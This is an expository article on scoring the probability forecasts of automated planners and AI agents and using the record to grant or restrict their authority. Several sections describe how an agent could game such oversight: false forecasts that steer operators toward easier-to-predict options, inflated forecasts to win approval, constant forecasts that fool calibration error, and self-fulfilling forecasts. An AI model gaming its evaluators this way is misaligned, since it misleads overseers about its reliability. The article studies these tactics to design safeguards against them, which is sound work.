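# Scoring the forecasts of automated planners and restricting their authority after repeated failures

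## How a planner's forecasts are recorded and scored

An automated planner selects or recommends actions based on their predicted effects. Examples include language-model agents that write software, driving software, and the risk models banks use to estimate possible losses. A planner's operator can require it to state its predictions in advance, score them against what happens, and use the resulting record to decide how much the planner may do without asking. By 1950, meteorologists had spent more than half a century debating how to score weather forecasters, and the scoring methods that resulted work for software with little change.

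### From forecast to authority

Suppose an agent plans changes to an online shop's software. Before each change, the agent states a forecast, which consists of a probability, a date and a test. For example, it might forecast an 80% chance that the change will still be running in fourteen days, with no rollback and no new fault in the payment system. The change then goes live, and after fourteen days somebody applies the test and records a yes or a no. Forecasters call this step resolution. A formula turns the forecast and the answer into a score, which joins the list of earlier scores. The operator then reviews the whole list and decides whether to maintain, expand or reduce the agent's authority, which is the set of actions it may take without a person's prior approval.

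Each forecast needs a time stamp from before the action. Its test has to be specific enough that two people would resolve it the same way, which rules out "improves the checkout". The track record should include every forecast, even those for changes that the agent abandoned halfway and those that nobody checked.

For a long task, the operator must also decide which outcome a forecast refers to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model work through simulated household and shopping tasks and estimate, at every step, its chance of completing the task. Hathidara compared each estimate with the final result rather than with the success of that step, because when many routes can lead to the goal, "the correct next step" is not well defined.

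These forecasts are conditional on the agent making the change, so they cannot be resolved if it never does. A forecast can also alter its own outcome, as when a low probability of success makes engineers watch a change more closely. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring assumes forecasts do not affect outcomes.

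### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau. His complaint, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), was that a forecaster could study the marking scheme instead of the weather and write down whatever scored best. He called this "hedging" and proposed a score against which it would not work. Let p be the stated probability of success, and let y be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over n forecasts,

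Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time gets 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. An 80% forecast that a change will survive scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores ranged from 0 to 2 and must be halved for comparison with modern ones.

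Why does this reward honesty? Suppose the agent believes that the chance of success is q and is considering what p to state. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's forecast p does not affect q(1 − q), and the squared term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals the true chance q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that an error of ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever the true chance. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds 0.01. The agent has an incentive to be honest, but it is weak when the forecast is already close to the true chance.

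Squaring the error means an agent expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes. If the operator scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an agent that believed in a 60% chance and forecast p would expect an error of 0.6 − 0.2p. That error is smallest at p = 1, so the agent would do best to claim certainty.

In Hathidara's experiments, a missing or garbled number counts as a forecast of 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the task succeeds or fails. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25, so an agent gains nothing by omitting its forecast. It would gain from omitting some forecasts if the operator left blank entries out of the score.

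The logarithmic score is the other common choice. It is −ln(p) when the plan succeeds and −ln(1 − p) when it fails. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, and lower is better, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A failed 80% forecast scores 1.61, a failed 99% forecast scores 4.61, and a failed 100% forecast scores infinity, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

The Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree about which of two flawed forecasters is better. Hoessly discusses an event with a true chance of 10%, for which one model says 0% and another says 25%. Suppose the event is an outage of the shop. Under the Brier score, the 0% model does better, with an expected score of 0.100 against 0.1125. Under the logarithmic score, it does infinitely worse, because the outage can happen and the penalty for having given it no chance is infinite. *Proper scoring rules for estimation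 and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that proper rules all rank the perfect forecaster first but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. An operator who mainly fears an accident that the agent ruled out has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score, or at least to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%.

There are infinitely many other proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007) gives the general theory. If scores are signed so that higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a strictly convex function of the true probability. Its curve sags in the middle, where outcomes are hardest to predict. Conversely, every strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule, and a parabola gives the Brier score. The theory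 also covers forecasts of quantities, such as the number of milliseconds that a change will save. These are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to "the result will be below x" for every possible x and adds up the scores.

### Ten plans at 80%

Suppose the agent gives 80% to each of ten changes and six survive. The six that survive add 0.04 each and the four that fail add 0.64 each, for a total of 2.80, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.28. Forecasting 60% every time would have scored 0.24, and forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, both better than the agent. The agent also does worse on the logarithmic score, with 0.78 against 0.67 for the constant 60%.

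Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, found a way to split such a figure into parts with different causes. Put all forecasts with the same stated value P into one group. Let w be the group's share of all the forecasts, f the frequency of success within the group, and b the frequency of success overall. Then, summing over the groups,

Brier score = Σ w(f − P)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

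The first sum measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the planner stated and how often the outcomes occurred. The sum after the minus sign is the separation term, which grows as the planner better distinguishes likely successes from likely failures. Meteorologists call this term "resolution", but here that word already means deciding an outcome. The remaining term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves.

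The agent's forecasts form one group because it said 80% every time. Miscalibration is (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04, separation is (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.04 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.28.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a reading that needs no sums. Replace each forecast by the frequency that actually followed it, here 60% in place of 80%, and score again. The improvement, from 0.28 to 0.24, is the miscalibration. Then compare these corrected forecasts with a constant forecast of the overall success rate. Whatever advantage they have is separation, and the agent's have none. Its ten forecasts contained no more information than a single number would have, and the number was too high. (Ten cases are few, though: an agent whose true rate was 80% would see six or fewer successes about one time in eight.)

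No forecaster can shrink the 0.24 term, which people often call irreducible. A forecaster can offset it through separation, but only if it can tell one change from another.

### Calibration and discrimination

A planner is calibrated if events to which it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to plans that succeed than to plans that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

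The table sets four invented forecasters to work on the same ten changes, six of which succeed.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 40% for the six successes, 30% for the four failures | 0.252 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.252 | 1 |
| 90% for five successes, 30% for one success and four failures | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

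A forecaster that always says 60% has perfect calibration if the event happens 60% of the time, but it has no discrimination. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Brier had also written that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, since the useful ones are mostly near 0% or 100%.

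The forecaster that gives 40% and 30% orders the ten changes perfectly, but its Brier score is worse than that of the constant 60% because it badly understates the chances of the good ones. An operator with enough past cases could correct its forecasts with a lookup table that turns 40% into "almost certainly yes" and 30% into "almost certainly no". No table can do this for the agent that gives 80% to everything. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, state the rule that statistical correction after the fact can repair calibration but cannot improve separation. The difference has some bearing on decisions about authority, because miscalibration calls for a correction factor, whereas a lack of discrimination means that the planner's forecasts don't show which of its plans a person ought to check.

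Language models show both faults in varying degrees. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, since superseded, to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 reached an AUROC of 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.79. Gemini stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions but got only 79% of those right. A single wrong answer given with a confidence of 100 makes a logarithmic score infinite. An operator who asks a planning agent for probabilities may well get numbers of this kind, although the study tested question answering rather than planning.

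### Skill relative to a baseline

A Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the cases were. Hoessly simulated forecasts for two medical questions. Perfect forecasts of who smokes had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that ran about ten percentage points too high had a much better (lower) median score, 0.064, because osteoporosis is rare in the data and a low forecast is nearly always close to the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same cases.

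When that is impossible, forecasters compute skill, the share of a simple baseline's error that the forecast removes:

skill = 1 − (score of the forecasts ÷ score of the baseline)

The shop's agent has a skill of 1 − 0.28/0.24, or about −0.17, against the constant 60%. A negative value means the baseline would have informed the operator better than the agent did. Brier's ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of the true frequency of rain, so their skill is about 0.55.

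How good a forecast looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. Brier pointed out that nobody knows the final frequency in advance, so a fair baseline would use an estimate from earlier records. Siegert goes further and calls the long-run average "often a poor choice", since anyone can use trends and seasons to improve on it. In his example, a set of forecasts of European summer temperatures has an average error score of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.22 for the long-run average and 0.18 for a simple rule based on the previous summer. Using the rule as the baseline instead of the average removes nearly half of the forecasts' apparent advantage. For the software agent, the equivalent baseline might be the survival rate of past changes of the same size to the same part of the program.

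Measures of discrimination need baselines too. Hathidara trained a model until its stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 across three sets of tasks. A predictor that used only the number of steps the model had taken and the amount of text it had written reached 0.79 to 0.86, matching or beating the trained confidence on two of the three sets.

If the baseline for a skill score is the success rate in the same cases being scored, the planner's own outcomes affect the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such a skill score is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. They credit Murphy with showing that the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. A baseline fixed beforehand is therefore safer when the record is short.

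### Expected calibration error and its bins

Reports on language models often give a single number for calibration, the expected calibration error or ECE. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, takes the gap between average forecast and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of forecasts in each:

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average forecast in the bin|

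If an agent gives every event an 80% chance and 60% of the events happen, its calibration error is |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.20. The measure is popular largely because this is easy to read as "twenty points off".

ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. The best forecaster in the table gave five changes a 90% chance of success, and all five succeeded. It gave another five a 30% chance, and one succeeded. Its forecasts were ten points too low for the first group and ten points too high for the second, so its ECE with ten bins is 0.10. With all ten forecasts in one bin, the average forecast and the success rate are both 60%, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this cancelling of opposite errors, and *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, grouping forecasts can only lower the apparent error.

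Narrow bins cause the opposite error, making a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose such a forecaster gives the ten changes slightly different numbers, all close to 60%, and an evaluator puts each in its own bin. Every success then shows a gap of about 0.4 and every failure one of about 0.6, so the ECE comes to about 0.48. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* shows that, for a miscalibration of a given size, the ratio of signal to noise grows with the number of forecasts and shrinks with the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves the ratio.

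This problem is worst for short records. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a defect of ECE that it falls as the sample grows even when calibration stays the same, so an agent with a long history will look better calibrated than an equally well-calibrated new one. Evaluators have tried smoothing and other substitutes for bins, but according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate a squared version of the error without some assumption about how the true success rate varies with the forecast. Dai and Wang describe a further problem specific to language models. Each of their six models put 78% to 92% of its answers on just three values, which leaves most bins nearly empty.

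Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper score, because a planner that always forecasts 60% gets an ECE of zero if 60% of the predicted events occur. ECE can help diagnose a planner whose Brier score is poor, but a planner that needs a low ECE to keep its authority has an incentive to give the same forecast every time.

### What a failure can mean

When one of the agent's changes brings down the payment system, the operator cannot tell from the outage alone what went wrong. The agent may have accurately forecast a 20% chance of failure and been unlucky. The forecast may have been wrong, and the real risk may have been 50%. Or the forecast may have been accurate, but the agent should never have made the change.

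A forecast score can reveal wrong forecasts only over many cases. A single score can't distinguish a wrong forecast from bad luck, since a failed 80% forecast scores 0.64 whether the true chance was 80% or 50%. Over many cases, the average score for always forecasting 80% approaches 0.16 if the true chance is 80%, and 0.34 if it is 50%. The average can still be noisy after hundreds of cases. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts for 300 cases of widely varying difficulty scored from 0.144 to 0.190 in 95% of the runs, and forecasts with random errors of up to twenty percentage points scored from 0.156 to 0.203.

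The Brier score doesn't penalize an agent for acting on a bad plan if its forecast was accurate. Suppose a change would gain the shop €1,000 if it works and cost €20,000 if it fails, and the agent correctly gives it a 90% chance of working. On average the change loses €1,100. An agent that makes a hundred such changes will have a good Brier score of about 0.09 and will have cost the shop about €110,000. An agent that gives a plan a 5% chance of working, carries it out anyway and fails will score 0.0025, which is even better because lower scores are better. Boeken and colleagues make the general point that a correct forecast is not the same as a desirable outcome.

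In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on the confidence they state. Models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both from 2025, could answer or skip exam questions. They gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored nothing for skipping. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is more than λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of ten. Whatever the penalty, the models stated much the same confidence and answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

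In the same experiment, on a set of very hard questions with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When the researchers instead applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule to the model's stated confidence, the average was −0.09. Skipping every question would have given 0. Roughly, then, most of the loss came from bad decisions about when to answer, and the remaining 0.09 came from overconfident forecasts, which made even the correct rule answer too often. The Brier score is the same under both policies because the stated confidence is the same.

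To catch bad choices, an operator has to record the planner's forecasts for every option it considered, including doing nothing, not just for the one it chose. The operator also has to record beforehand what each outcome is worth. The operator can then work out which option was best according to the planner's own forecasts, and count how often the planner chose a different one.

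## Why forecasts about one's own actions are hard to score

The Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty only when the forecast cannot affect what happens. Weather forecasts meet this condition, but a planner's forecasts do not if its operator reads them before deciding what to do, because they then help determine which events take place.

Suppose the online shop can make either change A, which has a true survival chance of 60%, or change B, which has one of 10%. The agent has both figures, and the operator makes whichever change has the higher forecast. If the agent reports them accurately, the operator makes change A, and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the agent instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the operator makes change B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false report improves the agent's score but leads the operator to make a change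 that will probably fail.

The track record would not expose this. The forecast for B was accurate, and over many such choices about 10% of the changes forecast at 10% would survive. The 5% forecast for A was false, but nobody made change A, so there is no outcome to compare it with. Boeken and colleagues call such a set of forecasts observationally correct, meaning right about the action taken, but not counterfactually correct.

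An agent gains by steering the operator to a worse option only when that option is easier to predict. The expected loss of an honest forecast, q(1 − q), is largest at 50%. If change A had a 95% chance of success, the expected loss would be 0.0475, and the agent would gain nothing by diverting the operator to B. The agent may have a reason to steer the operator away from plans that are worth trying but uncertain. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case, in which the best action can lead to any of m outcomes with equal probability and another action is certain to end badly. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1 for the certain failure and 1/m for the best action.

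The problem also affects groups of forecasters. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and the market cancels all trades on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, while one trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays traders for improving its forecasts, and this trader can improve only A's. If the trader reports honestly, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. The trader can expect to profit by correcting A's figure and pushing B's below 70%, because the manager then hires A. An operator creates the same incentive by having several agents revise one another's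 forecasts and rewarding each for its improvements.

### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the operator always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the forecaster's single best policy. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any selection method that gives some option no chance of being chosen.

Suppose the leading option has a forecast of 80%, so the operator will reject option C whether its forecast is 30% or 70%. One agent believes the correct forecast for C is 30%, another believes it is 70%, and they agree about everything else. Because C is rejected, it never produces an outcome to score, so both agents expect the same score from any given report. If honesty were uniquely best, the first agent would expect a better score from reporting 30% than from reporting 70%, and the second would expect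 the reverse. Both cannot be true when the agents expect the same scores.

This leaves an operator with two main approaches. One is to give every option some chance of being tried. The other is to stop trying to reward honesty about rejected options and ensure only that the agent gains nothing by steering the choice.

### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

Chen and colleagues take the first course. The operator picks at random, with some chance for every option, and divides each score by the chance that the option had. Suppose the shop makes the change with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other change 10% of the time. A loss on the first kind then counts 1/0.9 times, and a loss on the second counts ten times. Writing d for an option's chance,

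expected weighted loss = Σ d × (1/d) × (expected loss on that option)

= sum of the expected losses on all the options

The weight on each result cancels the chance that the change is made, so the agent can't improve its expected score by changing what the operator does. Honest forecasts for A and B have an expected weighted loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the agent reports 5% for A, its expected loss on A rises to (0.05 − 0.6)² + 0.24, or about 0.54, and the total rises to 0.63. The false forecast now worsens the agent's expected score because the shop still makes change A one time in ten, and the result then counts tenfold.

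As Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, the agent does not need to know each option's chance of being chosen, but it must trust that every option has one. The operator must sometimes make a change that looks bad, and also gets noisier scores. The table shows both effects for an honest agent.

| Chance of making the change with the lower forecast | Share of changes that survive | Largest weighted loss from one decision | Standard deviation of the weighted loss |
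|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 55% | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 81 | 2.56 |

At 1%, the random choices cost the shop almost nothing, but a single lucky success for B adds 81 to the agent's losses. To estimate the agent's average loss with a standard error of 0.05, the operator would need about 250 decisions at 10% and about 2,600 at 1%. Chen and colleagues show that no formula of this type avoids the trade-off. Any smooth scoring rule that makes honesty strictly best must scale scores inversely with the chance of the action, so the worst-case score grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

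Some options are too dangerous to include in any such draw. An operator would not accept a 1% chance of deleting the customer database to get better statistics, so the agent's forecasts about such options stay untested.

All this assumes a forecaster that maximizes its expected score. A trained system can come to behave like one without reasoning about the score, if training favors whatever scored well. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated simple learning agents that had separate clues about two urns and took turns forecasting each urn's type. When the system chose an urn at random and reweighted the scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always chose the urn with the best forecast, manipulation emerged, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. The result shows that learning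 alone can produce the problem, but the agents were far simpler than language models, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

Two proposals keep the choice deterministic. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer have the operator score forecasts against a private signal instead of the eventual outcome. The shop could run a hidden test on each proposed change and ask the agent to forecast the result. It could then score the forecast for every option, including those it rejects. The signal must be independent of the agent's own information, given the true quality of the change. It must also be informative about that quality, because the agent has an incentive to predict only the test. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), as Boeken and colleagues describe it, instead sets several forecasters against each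 other in a zero-sum game.

### Rewarding results as well as accuracy

The second approach ties the agent's reward to the operator's. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving a consultant shares in the project. Because the shares pay more when the project does well, the consultant has a reason to recommend the best action. If the operator sells the shares at gradually rising prices, the consultant buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, and so reveals how well the project is likely to go.

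For a yes-or-no outcome, one of their decision scoring rules amounts to a point for success minus the Brier loss. If the recommended change has a true chance q and the agent states p, the expected reward is

q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)²

The agent scores best by recommending the change with the highest q and stating p = q. In the shop's case, an honest forecast for A scores 0.36 on average, while steering the operator to B scores 0.01. The operator makes no random choices and still gets an honest forecast for the change that goes ahead.

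The operator loses detail about the range of possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rules of this kind can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation itself and the *expected* utility of the recommended action. Suppose the agent recommends a change worth €500 on average, and the shop values only the average. That could mean a steady gain of €500, or a 95% chance of gaining €1,000 and a 5% chance of losing €9,000. No rule that keeps the recommendation honest gives the agent a strict incentive to say which. A rule that rewarded the agent for predicting the spread correctly would also reward it for recommending actions with a predictable spread.

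Such a reward also measures forecasting skill poorly, because it rises when the tasks are easy. The operator can compute a plain Brier score alongside it, but if the agent's authority depends on that score, the agent again has an incentive to steer outcomes to improve it.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) draws a similar distinction. Getting honest forecasts for all options requires choosing among them at random, but getting an honest recommendation from a single expert does not, for a broad class of preferences that includes maximizing expected value. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of them bet on the project's failure.

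### When approval is itself worth something

So far, the agent has had a stake in the operator's choice of action only through its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and an ordinary proper score may be too weak to stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, so that the payment and the interest together act like a proper score. The mayor has to know how large the interest is, and uncertainty about it leaves some room for misreporting.

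An agent whose reward depends on acting without permission has this kind of interest in every decision. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) model an agent that gets a calibration score plus a reward for each action the operator approves. Suppose the operator approves actions with forecasts of at least 80%, and the true chance is 60%. Raising the forecast to 80% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier loss. If the score and the reward have equal weight, the agent gains by inflating its forecast whenever approval is worth more than 0.04.

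Lovén and colleagues also show that the number of resolved forecasts needed to detect inflation grows with the inverse square of its size. By their formula, about 150 are enough to detect an inflation of twenty percentage points with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, and about 600 are enough for ten points.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

A forecast can also alter the chance of the very event it describes, even when nobody is choosing between plans. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers take the forecast into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p, then

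true probability of a run = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the real probability once they are published. An honest system could therefore publish a calming 10% or an alarming 90% and be right either way.

The Brier score favors neither forecast, because the expected loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest available. A system can therefore get the best expected score by overstating the danger, which makes a run more likely.

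The problem extends beyond one formula. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about, except at the very edge of the scale. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. They also show that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is at most ten percentage points off if each ten-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by at most two points. An operator whose forecasts have little influence can therefore keep using ordinary scores with a known margin of error.

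For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by penalizing mistakes vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate.

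Developers can also change what training rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that repeatedly adjusts its forecast to fit the results of the previous one, treating those results as fixed. Under suitable conditions, it settles on a forecast that matches the results it produces, and it gets no reward for choosing one such forecast over another.

### What conditioning on the action achieves

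Some events have no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues use a stylized Covid-19 example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%. Many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it, so a forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. Two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it, solve the problem because both are correct whatever the policymakers do.

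Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no unrecorded common cause. The chance of success given the action is then the same whatever the forecast was. The shop breaks the first requirement if its engineers watch a change more closely because the forecast was low. It can fix this by including the level of monitoring in the action, so that the agent forecasts survival "if made with normal monitoring".

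Even then, ordinary proper scores can reward false forecasts, including forecasts about the option the operator chooses. Suppose the shop prefers change B because it is cheap, and makes it whenever its forecast reaches 20%. Otherwise it makes change A. The true chances are still 10% for B and 60% for A. If the agent reports honestly, the shop makes change A and the agent's expected loss is 0.24. If the agent reports 20% for B, the shop makes change B and the expected loss is only 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10, even though the false forecast is tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score is safe against every way an operator might respond to forecasts.

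Their first remedy applies when the operator takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. The agent's reward is the operator's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small bonus from a proper score for the action taken. The bonus must never exceed the smallest gap in expected utility between any two actions, so that the agent cannot gain from a worse action. It still rewards a full and honest forecast for the action taken, including the spread of results that Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules leave out. The operator needs to know the gap in advance. If two actions are closer in expected utility than the operator assumed, the bonus may lead the agent to favor the more predictable one.

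The second remedy removes the advantage of easy cases from the score. Steering pays because it lowers the q(1 − q) part of the expected Brier loss. Boeken and colleagues score an estimate of the other part alone, the squared error (p − q)². If an action with forecast p has succeeded in a share f of n attempts, the estimate is

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

The score for the ten changes that the agent forecast at 80%, of which six survived, is 0.04 − 0.24/9, or about 0.013. The subtraction corrects for luck, which accounts for two-thirds of the apparent miscalibration. With this score, an accurate forecast has an expected loss of zero whether the shop makes change A or change B, so the agent no longer gains by steering the choice.

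The planner doesn't lose by steering either, because a false forecast of 5% for A is penalized only if the shop sometimes makes change A. The method also needs at least two attempts at each action it scores. Few software changes are exact repeats, so in practice the operator would have to group similar ones. Its advantage over dividing by the chance of each action is that the operator doesn't have to know those chances.

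### Testing rejected plans in practice

The most direct check is to try some of the plans the operator would otherwise reject. Once the agent's forecasts for all the options are on record, the operator removes any option that is too harmful or hard to reverse, picks at random from the rest, and logs the probability each one had of being picked. Limited trials reduce the harm a bad plan can do. For example, the shop could release a doubtful change to 1% of its customers for a week, provided that the forecast was about that trial rather than a full release.

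Some actions affect everyone at once, such as new delivery charges for the whole country. The operator can keep a few randomly chosen regions on the old charges and use their outcomes to score the "do nothing" forecast. This comparison assumes that the charges in one region don't shift orders to another, and with only a handful of regions, a local event can obscure the effect of the new charges. Random selection can also help measure the influence of the forecasts themselves. If the shop hides the agent's forecasts from the engineers for a random tenth of its changes, it can compare the survival rates of changes with hidden and visible forecasts at the same stated probability. A difference larger than chance would explain suggests that people are reacting to the forecasts.

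Operators can also estimate the value of rejected options from old logs, a method known as off-policy evaluation. Suppose the agent proposed 200 rewrites, half of them on well-tested code and half on poorly tested code. The engineers approved 50 of the first kind, of which 40 succeeded, and 5 of the second kind, of which 1 succeeded. The raw success rate is 41 out of 55, or 75%, but it mostly describes the easy cases. Dividing each success by its chance of approval, 0.5 for well-tested code and 0.05 for the rest, gives

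(40/0.5 + 1/0.05)/200 = 50%

as the estimated success rate if the engineers had approved everything. The estimate is fragile. The single success on poorly tested code counts for twenty, so one more would have raised the result to 60%, and none would have lowered it to 40%.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the log. The approval chances must be right, and the engineers must not have relied on anything outside the log that affects success, such as a hunch about which rewrites were sound. The approved rewrites must not have changed the others' chances of success, and the code must not have changed much since. Every kind of plan also needs some chance of approval. If the engineers had never approved a rewrite of poorly tested code, there would be no results to reweight, and the track record should list the agent's forecasts for those rewrites as untested.

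## How a weak planner can earn a good record, and how audits guard against it

A planner that always forecasts the overall success rate is calibrated, but it has to know that rate. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a theorem showing that, for any sequence of yes-or-no events, even a forecaster that knows nothing about them can produce forecasts that are almost certain to be calibrated in the long run. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), the paper was rejected many times on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it came out seven years after the technical report.

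### Calibration without knowledge

The forecaster has to randomize. If it followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make each event happen if the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so no forecast would match how often the events happened. An opponent who knows only the odds of the next forecast can't do this.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent, who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any coin flips in it, it could work out the true chance of each event and state that chance, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Its forecasts would then differ from the observed frequencies only because of rounding and luck, and luck averages out. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent. Because both sides have finitely many strategies and may mix them at random, von Neumann's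 minimax theorem implies that one randomized strategy does well against every opponent. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing how the outcomes arise. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, which means 1,000 forecasts for an error of ten percentage points and 8,000 for five.

The proof establishes that the strategy exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a recipe that would fit in a spreadsheet. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and for each value x it keeps a running gap:

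G(x) = (successes when the forecast was x) − x × (number of times the forecast was x)

If some value has a gap of zero, the forecaster states that value. Otherwise, there are always two neighboring values where the lower has had too many successes and the higher too few. The forecaster picks one at random, with odds that make the average gap zero.

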